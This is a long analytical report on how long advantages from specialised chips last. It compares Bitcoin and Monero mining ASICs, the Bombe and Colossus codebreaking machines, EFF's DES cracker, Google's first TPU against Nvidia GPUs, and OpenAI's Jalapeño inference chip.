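From early 2013 to early 2015, the Bitcoin network's computing power doubled every 38 days, by Song and Aste's estimate, so a machine that arrived three months late missed 81% of the bitcoins it could have mined. From 2015 to 2020, computing power doubled every 198 days, and the same delay meant missing 27%. A supplier that delivered quickly could therefore beat one whose better chip came a few months later. HashFast and CoinTerra went out of business, partly because Bitfury had filled the network with efficient chips before theirs were ready.

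Companies that ran their own chips saved more time because they didn't have to package or ship machines or help customers set them up. Fortune (2017) quotes a critic of Bitmain who says it sells ASICs, operates mining farms and runs pools. Bitmain's size also led to accusations, including Vorick's that it had tried to block a competitor from manufacturing in China. Bitmain denied this.

One technique, ASICBoost, did resemble a secret design advantage. It is a mathematical shortcut that lets a chip reuse part of the work between attempts. Critics accused Bitmain of benefiting from it, and Bitmain acknowledged in *Regarding Recent Allegations and Smear Campaigns* that it can make a 20% difference in power efficiency. At the pace of 2016 to 2019, ordinary progress in mining chips would produce the same gain in six to eight months.

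### Hidden chips on Monero

Butterfly Labs and its rivals had raised their money in public, so it was widely known that ASICs were coming. Monero, another cryptocurrency, used a puzzle intended to keep ASICs out and let people mine with ordinary computers, so anyone who built an ASIC for it had a strong reason to keep it secret.

In early 2018 Monero's total computation rose suspiciously fast. BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, found that 90-day growth reached about 300%, so the total had roughly quadrupled. If ASICs had supplied all the growth, they would have made up at least three-quarters of the network. But some of the growth could have come from new GPU miners or from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which HackerNoon lists among the possible sources of Monero's unexplained computation.

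Vorick gave a more specific account in *The State of Cryptocurrency Mining* (May 2018). Citing his own sources, he wrote that secret ASICs had been mining Monero since early 2017, undetected for almost a year. He reported an estimate that they supplied more than half of the network's computation for nearly all that time, enough for their owners to have attacked the currency. The dates and the share are uncertain because, according to Unchained, Vorick could not reveal how he knew. He also had an interest in the matter because his company, Obelisk, sold mining ASICs.

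At the start of April 2018, developers and users changed Monero's mining puzzle. Such a change lets observers estimate how much computation hidden chips had been supplying, because all of it disappears from the public total at once. If the total falls by 60% and nobody else stops or starts mining, the chips had been supplying 60%. The estimate will be too high if some GPU miners are slow to update their software, and too low if others join because there is less competition.

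### Making a chip worthless

A very small change to the mining puzzle can erase in a day a lead that ASICs might have held over GPUs for a decade. Every computer that keeps a copy of a cryptocurrency's payment list checks each new block against the rules. Suppose the new rules add one extra operation in the middle of the hash function. GPU miners download a new program and carry on. The ASIC still computes the old function just as fast, but its owner cannot rewire it for the new one, so the other computers reject its blocks.

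Sia, a cryptocurrency for buying online storage, used this method more selectively. CoinDesk (2018) reports that Sia's planned change would disable chips from Bitmain and another manufacturer, Innosilicon, while Obelisk's machines kept working. The chips it would disable supplied most of Sia's computation. Vorick, Sia's lead developer, expected that the two companies might replace them in three or four months if they moved as fast as possible. Until then, Obelisk's customers would have the network almost to themselves. This lead came from a decision about the rules, made by people with a stake in one of the chips.

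Chip designers can guard against rule changes by trading some efficiency for flexibility. BitMEX speculated that Bitmain might have done this after Monero's change. Disabling chips can also make the currency itself less secure. Vorick called the loss of so much computation a short-term step backwards for Sia's security, since an attacker would need less hardware to gain a majority.

### What carries over to AI

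Taylor saw Bitcoin as an early example of a wider trend in which companies with enough users find it worthwhile to build ASICs for their own data centres, and he cited Google's AI chips as another example. AI developers also depend on foundries and lose out when their chips arrive late. Visible profits attract imitators in AI as they did in mining, where Taylor counted more than 37 separate ASIC projects by 2017.

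Copying an AI chip takes longer than copying a mining chip. A mining chip repeats one small circuit many times and needs almost no memory or software, so a few enthusiasts could go from founding a company to mining in seven months. OpenAI took about 16 months just to reach tape-out with Jalapeño. An advanced AI chip also costs over a thousand times as much to design as Avalon's did, so few companies can afford to try.

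On the other hand, a developer with slower AI chips can catch up through software. A training method that needs a tenth of the computation cancels a tenfold hardware lead unless the leader adopts it too. In Bitcoin mining, the best-known shortcut saves only about 20%, and a miner who wants a larger gain needs more or better chips.

Nobody can change the rules of AI overnight to disable a competitor's hardware. A new kind of model may suit some chips badly, but most AI chips are programmable enough to run it, only less efficiently. Secrecy may be easier in AI in one respect, because AI developers publish no running total of the computation they use. Monero's users could see such a total for their network and still seem to have missed the hidden ASICs for almost a year.

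## Codebreaking machines and leads kept by secrecy

Monero's hidden miners may have kept their secret for about a year, while Britain hid its codebreaking machines from Germany for almost five years during the Second World War. The public heard about the work only in 1974. The machines used rotors and electronic valves instead of chips, but like ASICs, they were designed for one task.

Codebreakers need secrecy more than miners or chess programmers do, because an enemy that learns somebody is reading its messages can change the cipher, which may make the machine useless.

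### Searching for Enigma's settings

The German armed forces enciphered radio messages with a machine called Enigma. Each keystroke sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through three rotors, whose wiring changed the letter several more times. The rotors turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. The recipient needed the same rotors, rotor order, starting positions and plugboard connections to read the message. Each rotor had 26 positions, so three rotors in a given order had 26³, or 17,576, possible starting positions.

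*Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how Poland broke the Enigma cipher first. The mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors with equations and with documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. In 1938 he designed the bomba, which linked six copies of Enigma and ran them through all 17,576 rotor positions. German operators enciphered each message's starting position twice, and the bomba searched for rotor positions that could have produced the resulting pattern. Poland built six of these machines. Each did the work of about a hundred people, and together they found a day's settings in about two hours.

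The bomba worked well for only about a month. In December 1938 Germany gave its operators two more rotors to choose from, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60, so Poland would have needed about ten times as many machines. In July 1939, with a German invasion looming, Poland showed Britain and France everything it had.

Alan Turing, at Britain's codebreaking centre in Bletchley Park, wanted a machine that would still work if the Germans stopped enciphering the starting position twice, as they later did. His Bombe started from a crib, a guess at some of the words in a message. At each rotor position, electric currents traced what the crib implied about the plugboard. Most positions led to a contradiction, such as one letter plugged to two others, and the Bombe rejected them. Another mathematician, Gordon Welchman, added a circuit that used the fact that if A is plugged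 to E, then E is plugged to A. This cut the surviving positions from thousands to a few, which the staff checked separately.

The Bombe's fastest drum turned about 100 times a minute and tried 26 positions per turn, so the machine could test all 17,576 positions in about seven minutes. A clerk testing one position every ten seconds would need 49 hours. Operators needed 35 to 50 minutes to set up the connections and rotor positions, much longer than the run itself.

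| Machine | Cipher | In use from | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish bomba | Enigma | November 1938 | 6 |
| British Bombe | Enigma | August 1940 | about 210 |
| US Navy Bombe | four-rotor Enigma | summer 1943 | 121 |
| Colossus | Tunny | early 1944 | 10 by May 1945 |

### Colossus

Hitler and his high command sent their most important messages by teleprinter, using a cipher that the British called Tunny. Copeland's *Colossus* describes it as technically more sophisticated than Enigma. The Tunny machine had twelve wheels. Colossus, an electronic computer designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, found the starting positions of five of them, the chi wheels. Codebreakers then worked out the other seven by hand (Haigh 2019, diagram).

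Colossus read a message from a loop of paper tape running at 30 miles an hour. It imitated the chi wheels electronically, tried different starting positions for them and counted how often a certain pattern appeared. The right position tended to give the highest count. Times Higher Education's *The titans who won key battle* gives the second model's speed as 25,000 characters a second. Stanford University's *The History of the Lorenz Cipher and the Colossus Machine* describes that model as five times as fast as the first, which would put the first at about 5,000.

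The first two chi wheels had 41 and 31 positions, or 1,271 combinations. The first Colossus could test them all on a 5,000-character message in 21 minutes, and the second in about four. A clerk comparing one character a second would have taken about 74 days, although no clerk worked this way. In August 1941 a German operator mistakenly sent two long messages with the same settings, which let the British deduce how the Tunny machine worked without seeing one. By July 1942 they were reading current messages by hand, more than a year before Colossus arrived.

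### The four-rotor interruption

The German navy used Enigma more carefully than the army and air force did. It chose its three rotors from a set of eight, which gives 336 possible orders, and put much of its text into code before enciphering it. Britain recovered the unknown rotors from captured submarines in 1940, but could not read the messages until it captured codebooks and settings from the submarine U-110 in May 1941. By June it was reading U-boat messages as soon as the Germans did.

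Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that they were sinking fewer ships and suspected that the Allies had broken their cipher. The German High Command assured him that nobody could break Enigma. He had a fourth rotor added anyway, and the U-boats began using it officially in February 1942. The extra rotor multiplied the number of starting positions by 26, to 456,976, and the existing Bombes could not find the settings.

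Bletchley already knew the new rotor's wiring, because a U-boat had sent one message in both the four-rotor and three-rotor versions, but it still took ten months to read U-boat messages again. In October 1942, two British sailors drowned while retrieving codebooks from a sinking submarine, U-559. With these books, the codebreakers discovered in December that U-boats set the fourth rotor to neutral when they sent weather reports, because the weather stations on shore had only three-rotor machines. The old methods could therefore find the settings of the other three rotors, leaving only 26 positions of the fourth rotor to try.

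By then the US Navy was developing its own Bombe. Britain had been slow to share the details, and *History of The Bombe Project* (1944), a US Navy memorandum, records that a British officer warned his superiors that the Americans would not accept this. In July 1942 two US officers brought wiring diagrams home from Bletchley. Joseph Desch, an engineer at the National Cash Register Company in Ohio, then designed a machine whose fastest rotor turned 1,725 times a minute, about 17 times as fast as the British drum. Desch's machine completed a four-rotor run in twenty minutes. Turing was unimpressed when he visited Ohio, but by 1944 Britain had left the U-boat problem to the Americans because its own four-rotor machines performed poorly. The US Navy's Bombes also spent 45% of their time on other German messages, under British direction.

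Sharing the secret therefore prolonged the lead, although many more people had to keep quiet. About 600 women of the US Navy helped build the machines without being told what they were for. One engineer gave them wire in 28 colours so they wouldn't notice that the rotors had 26 contacts, one for each letter of the alphabet.

### How much the machines contributed

Wilcox reports that some historians think the war could have lasted up to two years longer if the Allies had not read Enigma. The machines account for only part of this effect. In June 1941 Bletchley didn't need Bombes to read naval messages, because it had captured the settings. The US Bombes arrived too late to turn the Battle of the Atlantic. Dönitz began withdrawing from the North Atlantic on 22 May 1943, and the first American prototype made its first successful run six days later. Allied forces then sank most of Germany's refuelling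 submarines that summer, but historians disagree about how much codebreaking contributed compared with radar and longer-range aircraft.

The machines mattered most when captured material ran out. By the end of June 1943, they were the only way to read U-boat messages. Colossus had a similar role, because mathematicians had already broken Tunny but still needed a faster way to find the settings. Copeland calls Colossus one of the most important tools for breaking German codes.

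The Allies worked hard to protect this lead. Before attacking a target they had found through Enigma, they usually sent an aircraft over it, so that the Germans would think it had been spotted from the air. But the Allies were as complacent about their own messages as the Germans were. German codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher at the same time, and used the messages to direct U-boats towards ships.

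### A machine built for publicity

In the 1990s, banks and businesses around the world relied on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. A DES key is a string of 56 binary digits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Anyone who can try them all can read a message encrypted with DES. In June 1997 the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, told Congress that the government could not do this quickly enough to be useful.

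The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, suspected that officials were understating how easy it was to break DES. *Overview*, the first chapter of EFF's book *Cracking DES*, points out that the official estimates all assumed general-purpose computers. One was also badly miscalculated. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, testified that volunteers had needed 96 days to find a 56-bit key and would have needed 7,000 years to find a 64-bit one. Eight more bits make the search 256 times as long, so the correct estimate was about 67 years.

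EFF decided to build a machine and publish the design. Each of the machine's ASICs held 24 search circuits, and each circuit tried 2.5 million keys a second. The circuits checked whether a key turned the message into something plausible, such as letters and punctuation, and passed the few that did to an ordinary PC. On 15 July 1998 the machine found the key to a test message after 56 hours and won a $10,000 prize.

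EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of $210,000, with $80,000 spent on design and testing and $130,000 on parts. Fewer than ten people worked on the project, all part-time, and volunteers wrote the software. EFF signed the contract for the chips only ten months before the machine won. The FAQ gives a total of about 1,500 chips, while Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* reports more than 1,800. The 37,050 circuits running at the end would fill 1,544 chips, so the manufacturing faults mentioned in the FAQ may explain the difference.

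EFF compared the 56 hours with the previous record of 39 days, set earlier in 1998 by tens of thousands of volunteers' computers. The machine finished 17 times as fast, partly through luck, because it found its key after trying 25% of the possibilities, while the volunteers had to try about 85%. It tested keys about five times as fast as the volunteers had on average. A typical search would have taken it four and a half days.

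The machine's lead in raw speed lasted six months at most. EFF (1999) reports that in January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers together found another key in less than 23 hours, trying more than 240 billion keys a second. If the machine was still trying about 92 billion, the volunteers were trying about 150 billion. But the volunteers could not have read anyone's messages secretly. Whitfield Diffie, who had helped to invent modern cryptography and had warned since 1975 that the DES key was too short, argues in *Foreword to Cracking DES* (Diffie, 1998) that real codebreaking requires hardware that its owner can keep out of sight.

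### How cheaply others could have done it

The EFF machine was less cost-efficient than a design that Michael Wiener, a cryptographer at a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, had published in 1993. Wiener's machine would have cost about $1 million and found a key in three and a half hours on average. Matching that speed with copies of EFF's machine would have cost about $6.5 million. Wiener's machine existed only on paper, but a government agency with more money and better chips than EFF could probably have built something close to it. According to Diffie, Wiener remarked that a director at his company could have hidden the cost in an ordinary budget.

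EFF thought that similar machines could have been built up to ten years earlier, though they would have been slower or more expensive. It guessed that the NSA was already on its fourth or fifth generation. This was a guess about what the agency could afford, and EFF had no evidence that such machines existed. Secrecy makes these leads hard to count. Historians know about the Bombe because somebody eventually disclosed it, and a machine that was never disclosed would not appear in any list of examples.

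The price continued to fall. In 2006 COPACOBANA, a machine made from FPGAs, cracked DES for about $10,000. Its builders did not have to order custom chips, so no chip designer or factory needed to know what they were doing. By 2012 members of the public could use a cloud service to recover a DES key in about a day. However, those who depended on DES could easily protect themselves by encrypting each message three times with different keys, which made searching every key infeasible on any of these machines.

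### Could an AI chip stay secret?

The Bombe stayed secret partly because the German High Command was sure that Enigma was safe and did not look hard for evidence that it wasn't. AI developers watch one another more closely. News that Anthropic might make its own chips leaked while the company was still considering it. A rival would probably know that a chip was coming, though it might still underestimate how good the chip would be.

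Discovery would also do less harm to an AI developer than to a codebreaker, because a rival cannot make the chip useless and has to design a better one. Secrecy would mainly delay the rival's start. If the chip took as long as Jalapeño to reach tape-out, and then the usual six months to manufacture, a rival that learned of it only when it entered use would start almost two years later than one that knew from the beginning.

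Codebreakers could also use their results without revealing the source. An AI developer that sells access to its models cannot hide much of an advantage from its chips, because customers notice how fast the models run and what they cost. If it used the chips only for training or its own research, outsiders would see better models but could not easily tell whether these came from better chips, better methods or more hardware. The developer would, however, give up whatever it could have earned by using the chips to serve customers.

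Suppliers are the hardest part of keeping a chip project secret. One British company built most of Britain's Bombes and one American company built the US Navy's, both under wartime secrecy, and neither was supplying Germany. If EFF had wanted secrecy, its order for a couple of thousand simple chips would hardly have attracted attention. An advanced AI chip has to be made by one of a few foundries, which also work for the developer's competitors. A foundry can promise to keep a design confidential, but a very large order takes up capacity that other customers want, and they may work out why they can't get it. Memory makers and design partners such as Broadcom also know something about the project.

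A government with its own foundry could avoid most of these suppliers, but the chip would lose some of its advantage if the foundry was a generation or two behind TSMC. The government would also need data centres and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than EFF's six cabinets.

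## Custom AI chips against Nvidia's, 2015 to 2026

Google also kept its first AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), secret, but only for about a year. It began using the TPU in its data centres in 2015 and announced it in May 2016. The chip ran Google's neural networks about 15 times as fast as the Nvidia GPU of the time. Nvidia released a GPU with similar circuits in December 2017. About a decade after the TPU, OpenAI's Jalapeño chip produces more total output per kilowatt than the GPUs in OpenAI's own published comparison, but less than twice as much. A newer Nvidia system reached customers before Jalapeño did.

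### Google's first TPU

According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google's engineers had been discussing special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that needed it could run almost free on spare computers. In 2013 they forecast that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. This led them to design an inference chip, with the goal of ten times the price-performance of a GPU. They had it running in 15 months, while Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

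A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the results. The TPU does this in its matrix unit, a grid of 256 × 256 small circuits that each multiply two 8-bit whole numbers and add the product to a running total. The chip runs at 700 million cycles a second. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately, its peak speed is

256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

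The parameters stay fixed in the grid while the inputs enter from the left and move along by one circuit every cycle. Engineers call this a systolic array, because data pulses through it like blood. Each input read from memory is used by 256 circuits, which saves a lot of energy. Control circuits occupy only 2% of the chip. Google compared the chip with Nvidia's K80, a GPU with 2,496 32-bit multipliers on each chip.

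The comparison used six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's work. The TPU was no faster than the K80 on one network and 60 times as fast on another. Weighted by how much Google used each kind of network, the TPU was 15.3 times as fast on average. Its performance per watt was 14 to 16 times the K80's for whole servers, or 25 to 29 times excluding the host computer's power consumption.

The TPU did this while averaging less than a quarter of its peak speed on the six networks. Its memory supplied 34 billion bytes a second, about a fifth of the K80's rate, so the grid was often idle until data arrived. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast.

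Microsoft was installing FPGAs for similar work in 2015. They ran image-recognition networks 2.3 times as fast as a server with ordinary processors, while the TPU was 40 to 70 times as fast as a somewhat better server. So Google was well ahead of other companies' special-purpose hardware as well as Nvidia's chips.

### The seven-millisecond limit

The size of Google's lead depended on how quickly it wanted answers. A chip works more efficiently when it handles many requests in a batch, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But a larger batch takes longer to finish. The developers of Google's most heavily used type of network wanted 99% of requests done within 7 milliseconds. The table compares the two chips' performance on one such network.

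| Chip | Requests per batch | Time within which 99% finish | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 16 | 6.7 ms | 13,461 |
| K80 | 64 | 8.3 ms | 36,465 |
| TPU | 200 | 7.0 ms | 225,000 |
| TPU | 250 | 10.0 ms | 280,000 |

Under the 7-millisecond limit, the TPU handled almost 17 times as many requests as the K80. If Google had accepted 8.3 milliseconds, a difference no user would notice, the K80 could have used the larger batch, and the TPU's lead would have been only six- to eightfold.

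Google made other choices that favoured its chip. It turned off a faster clock setting on the K80 that made one network run 1.4 times as fast, because the extra heat would have meant fewer GPUs per server. It also left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs, because they lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required. The K80 was a fair choice for a data centre in 2015, but Nvidia could have offered stronger competition.

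### How Nvidia absorbed the lead

If GPUs had kept improving at their usual 40% a year, they would have taken about eight years to close a 15-fold gap. Nvidia closed it in about three by giving its GPUs the two features that had helped the TPU most.

| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Number format | Rated power | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
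| Nvidia K80 (one of two chips) | 2014 | 2.8 | 32-bit | 150 W | 0.02 |
| Google TPU | 2015 | 92 | 8-bit | 75 W | 1.2 |
| Nvidia P40 | 2016 | 47 | 8-bit | 250 W | 0.2 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit | 300 W | 0.4 |
| Nvidia T4 | 2018 | 130 | 8-bit | 70 W | 1.9 |

The P40's fast 8-bit arithmetic gave it half the TPU's peak speed. The V100, the first GPU of Nvidia's Volta generation, added 640 matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Each multiplied a pair of 4 × 4 matrices every cycle, which takes 64 multiplications. The V100 could therefore do 40,960 multiplications per cycle, compared with the TPU's 65,536, but its clock ran more than twice as fast.

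Google's lead in peak speed lasted almost three years, until Nvidia's V100. Its lead in peak speed per watt lasted about three and a half years, until Nvidia's T4. Peak speeds are an imperfect guide because the TPU rarely came near its peak. A GPU with faster memory could have matched the TPU's actual output sooner, or later if it had difficulty meeting the 7-millisecond limit. Three years is a reasonable estimate of the lead, but it could be off by a year either way.

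Absorption happens when the main supplier builds a specialised feature into a product that anyone can buy. It ends a lead more thoroughly than a rival's private chip would, because every competitor gets the feature at once. The supplier can also spread the design cost over far more chips than one company could use, and its customers can keep most of their existing software. A custom chip then has an advantage only if it has features the supplier hasn't copied or leaves out features the supplier has to include.

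Google had almost no lead in training chips. Its second TPU, the first that could train networks, appeared in May 2017, the same month Nvidia announced the V100. Later TPUs stayed competitive but did not repeat the success of the first TPU. Google's engineers reported in 2023 that the fourth generation, introduced in 2021, was 5 to 87% faster than Nvidia's A100, depending on the test. GPUs improving at 40% a year close a gap of that size in about two months to two years.

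In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from a rival, Groq, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, one of the TPU's original engineers. Groq's inference chips keep a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself. This memory is very fast but holds little, so a large model needs hundreds of chips. Because Groq's design was already finished, Nvidia could respond within months by combining it with Vera Rubin, its 2026 system of Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. The GPUs have enough memory for large models and long conversations, and the Groq chips help produce each token quickly.

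### How Jalapeño works

Jalapeño also multiplies matrices in systolic arrays, but its arrays can handle smaller blocks than a TPU's, which makes it easier for one chip to run models of many shapes. A large array can waste time and capacity. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, a 256 × 256 grid covers a 600 × 600 matrix in nine steps, taking 18 microseconds in all. A 512 × 512 grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so the total is 32 microseconds, and much of the grid goes unused.

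When a language model generates text, the speed of a chip's memory matters more than the speed of its arithmetic. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño reads 15.4 trillion bytes a second from HBM4, the newest type of fast memory for AI chips. The revised version now in manufacture can do 13.4 quadrillion calculations a second on 4-bit numbers, so it must do about 870 calculations with each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

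A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, and using it once takes a multiplication and an addition. That is four calculations per byte, so a chip generating text for one user would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. To use its full capacity, the chip would have to apply each parameter to about 220 users' text every time it read that parameter from memory. Sharing helps less in practice, because the chip must also reread the data it has stored about each user's conversation, which it can't use for anyone else. By Patel and Singh's figures, that data takes up 43 gigabytes for a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B, whose parameters take up 140 gigabytes.

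GPUs have a second problem with small groups of users. Data passes through a complicated memory system, and each step has fixed delays for starting work and waiting for other circuits to finish. With hundreds of users, these delays overlap with useful work, but with one user they add up. For example, DeepSeek R1 passes every token through 61 layers in turn. The Nvidia system's fastest time in OpenAI's test was 5.9 milliseconds a token, or about 97 microseconds a layer. Jalapeño took 1.43 milliseconds, or about 23 microseconds a layer. At that speed, a delay of even a few microseconds per layer adds noticeably to the total time.

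OpenAI reduced these delays by dividing each chip into slices. Each slice has its own cores and nearby memory, and a separate network coordinates the slices. Engineers decide in advance where to put parameters and conversation notes, so most data travels a short distance. A rack holds 128 directly linked chips, and up to 16 racks can work as one system of 2,048 chips.

OpenAI also chose not to divide its chips into specialised groups. Reading a prompt depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while writing the answer depends mostly on memory speed, so many GPU operators assign the two jobs to separate machines. That works well when the balance between the two jobs is steady, but when it shifts, one group of machines sits idle while requests queue for the other. Any Jalapeño chip can do either job. This is a fairly general design for an ASIC, and Shan and colleagues reject the common description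 of it as a chip only for OpenAI's models.

### From 1.7 to 104 times

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three publicly available models, with requests of about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The table gives Jalapeño's lead over Nvidia's GB200 on the first model and over the GB300 on the other two. All output figures are per kilowatt.

| Model | Maximum output | Time to finish a request | Fastest speed for one user | Output at the GPU's fastest speed |
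|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9× | 1.7× | 2.7× | 54× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7× | 3.6× | 4.1× | 104× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5× | 3.4× | 3.8× | 56× |

DeepSeek R1 shows where the largest figure comes from. When speed for each user doesn't matter, Jalapeño processes 19,641 tokens a second per kilowatt and the GB300 processes 11,781, a lead of 1.7 times. The fastest the GB300 can write for one user is 169 tokens a second, and at that speed its output falls to 118 tokens a second per kilowatt, 1% of its maximum. Jalapeño can write for each user at the same speed and still process 12,258, or 62% of its maximum. The lead is therefore

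1.67 × (62.4% / 1.0%) ≈ 104

Few companies would run a GB300 that fast for each user, since they could serve a hundred times as many tokens by letting each user wait longer. On Kimi K2.5, the lead is 56-fold at 182 tokens a second per user and 1.5-fold at maximum output. In between, at 100 tokens a second per user, Shan and colleagues report a lead of more than 9-fold over the next-best chip.

Which lead matters depends on how the model is used. At 169 tokens a second, a model writes roughly 30 times as fast as a person reads, so someone chatting with it gains little from more speed. An AI agent that writes and checks software may need to produce 100,000 tokens one after another, which takes about ten minutes at 169 tokens a second but less than two and a half at Jalapeño's top speed of 700. Companies selling fast agents could benefit from something closer to the larger leads, while a company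 that processes documents overnight would benefit only from the lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times.

The efficiency comparison also depends on how power is measured. OpenAI divided output by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño stayed at or below 550 watts in these tests, so using its rated power somewhat understates its efficiency. But the chips use only part of the electricity. A Jalapeño rack and the neighbouring rack of host computers together draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip.

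Shan and colleagues watched OpenAI's engineers run the benchmark, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. Shan's team also points out that short, single requests are much easier to optimise for than the long conversations of real agents, which strain other parts of the system. OpenAI reports a larger advantage on its most advanced models but has not published those results.

### Jalapeño and Vera Rubin

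Nvidia finalized Rubin's design for manufacture in October 2025, a month before OpenAI finalized Jalapeño's. Both chips use the same generation of transistors. Jalapeño performed better than this closer rival per megawatt, but only about as well per dollar.

Shan and colleagues also report that Vera Rubin produces 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the GB200. That figure compares early Rubin results with the GB200 as it ran in 2025, when its software was similarly immature. OpenAI's figure of 1.5 to 1.9 for Jalapeño comes from a comparison with Blackwell systems after Nvidia had spent longer improving their software, so the gap between the two figures does not show that Rubin is far superior to Jalapeño.

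Only the Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five. If it helped Jalapeño as much, OpenAI's chip would move well ahead of Rubin per dollar too. But both systems were at an early stage. Better software alone more than doubled Jalapeño's output at some speeds in less than two weeks, and Nvidia's engineers can look for similar gains. The Rubin figures came from engineering samples at the cloud company CoreWeave, so they may also understate what the finished system can do.

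Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage exists because OpenAI pays Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's. Nvidia could reduce that part by cutting its prices, without changing its chips. A lead in output per megawatt is harder to erase, and OpenAI wants that lead most because it has more trouble finding electricity than money.

### When the chips will be in use

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced any Jalapeño chips in regular service and was still arranging places to put them. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) reports talks about installing some 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that OpenAI would lease from SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank. That much power could run at most 240,000 chips at 1,250 watts each, and fewer after cooling. A typical design cost of half a billion dollars, spread over 240,000 chips,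 comes to about $2,100 per chip.

OpenAI planned to begin the first installations by the end of 2026, and its data-centre partners are collecting reliability data until January. The next goal is 100 megawatts. Most of the chips are due only in late 2027. In its June announcement, OpenAI described gigawatt-scale deployment, but over several generations of chip.

Jalapeño was not yet in working use, so its lead had not begun. A rough estimate of its size when the chips arrive starts from the 1.7-fold lead over the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 at maximum output. The revised chip should add about 25% to performance per watt. Between August 2026 and the end of 2027, efficiency in leading AI supercomputers would improve by about 48% at its past rate of 34% a year:

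1.7 × 1.25 / 1.48 ≈ 1.4

At the same rate, a 1.4-fold lead would last a little over a year. The estimate treats the GB300 as typical of what competitors had in August 2026, and software could raise or lower it. It also assumes smooth progress, although Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year.

By August 2026, OpenAI was already far along in developing its second chip and was working on a third. If its chips arrive on time and improve as quickly as Nvidia's, OpenAI could stay slightly ahead for years. It would still depend on Nvidia for training, and it plans to keep buying GPUs for inference too.

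Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that OpenAI has left open the possibility of a rollout to other users, though it expects its own needs to keep it busy for a long time.

### TPUs, Trainium and Cerebras

Google introduced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026 and for the first time made separate chips for training and inference. The training chip, TPU 8t, works in groups of up to 9,600. The inference chip, TPU 8i, does 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit calculations a second and reads 8.6 trillion bytes a second from memory. On paper, the revised Jalapeño does a third more calculations a second than TPU 8i and reads from memory almost 80% faster. Google's chip uses an older type of memory, which explains part of the gap and should be fairly easy to fix in the next generation.

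Amazon began shipping Trainium3, its first 3-nanometre chip, in December 2025. Like the TPU, it uses large arrays that work best on big batches or on models whose dimensions are multiples of the array size.

Google has rented its TPUs to customers since 2018, and Amazon rents out its Trainium chips. Anthropic uses both for Claude, even though Google develops competing models. Cloud companies have good reason to share their chips because they want to recover the cost and fill their data centres. They can still reserve the newest chips for themselves or charge competitors more, which gives them an advantage, though a smaller one than exclusive use would.

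A company can spend heavily on AI chips for years without producing a good one. Shan and colleagues write that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes have yet to succeed, although both started long before OpenAI's. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of AI accelerator revenue, and Nvidia alone is likely to hold 70 to 75% of the market for the rest of the decade.

The fastest chip for a single user may be Cerebras's, which anyone can buy. It keeps a model's parameters in memory spread across the wafer-sized chip, next to the circuits that use them. In August 2025 Cerebras advertised about 3,000 tokens a second on GPT-OSS 120B, about twice the 1,459 that Jalapeño reached a year later. But each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion 4-bit parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes, needs at least 12 wafers. Cerebras's customers include OpenAI, which already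 uses its hardware for its fastest service. Jalapeño's advantage is that it can be quick and serve many users cheaply at the same time, but Cerebras was selling very fast answers before OpenAI had a chip.

### Building the model into the chip

Some start-ups have given up flexibility that Google, Amazon and OpenAI kept. In 2024, Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers, the type of network behind almost all of today's language models. It can run any company's transformer, old or new, but would lose its value if developers moved to a different type of network. GPUs already have fast matrix units, so Etched has to gain its advantage by leaving out general-purpose circuits, such as those that let a GPU run other kinds of program.

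Taalas builds a single model, including its parameters, into each chip. This avoids fetching the parameters from separate memory, which is the main thing that slows a language model down. In early 2026 the company advertised about 17,000 tokens a second for one user on Llama 3.1 8B, more than ten times Jalapeño's speed on GPT-OSS. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. If one chip holds 8 billion parameters, a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips, and sending data between them would take time.

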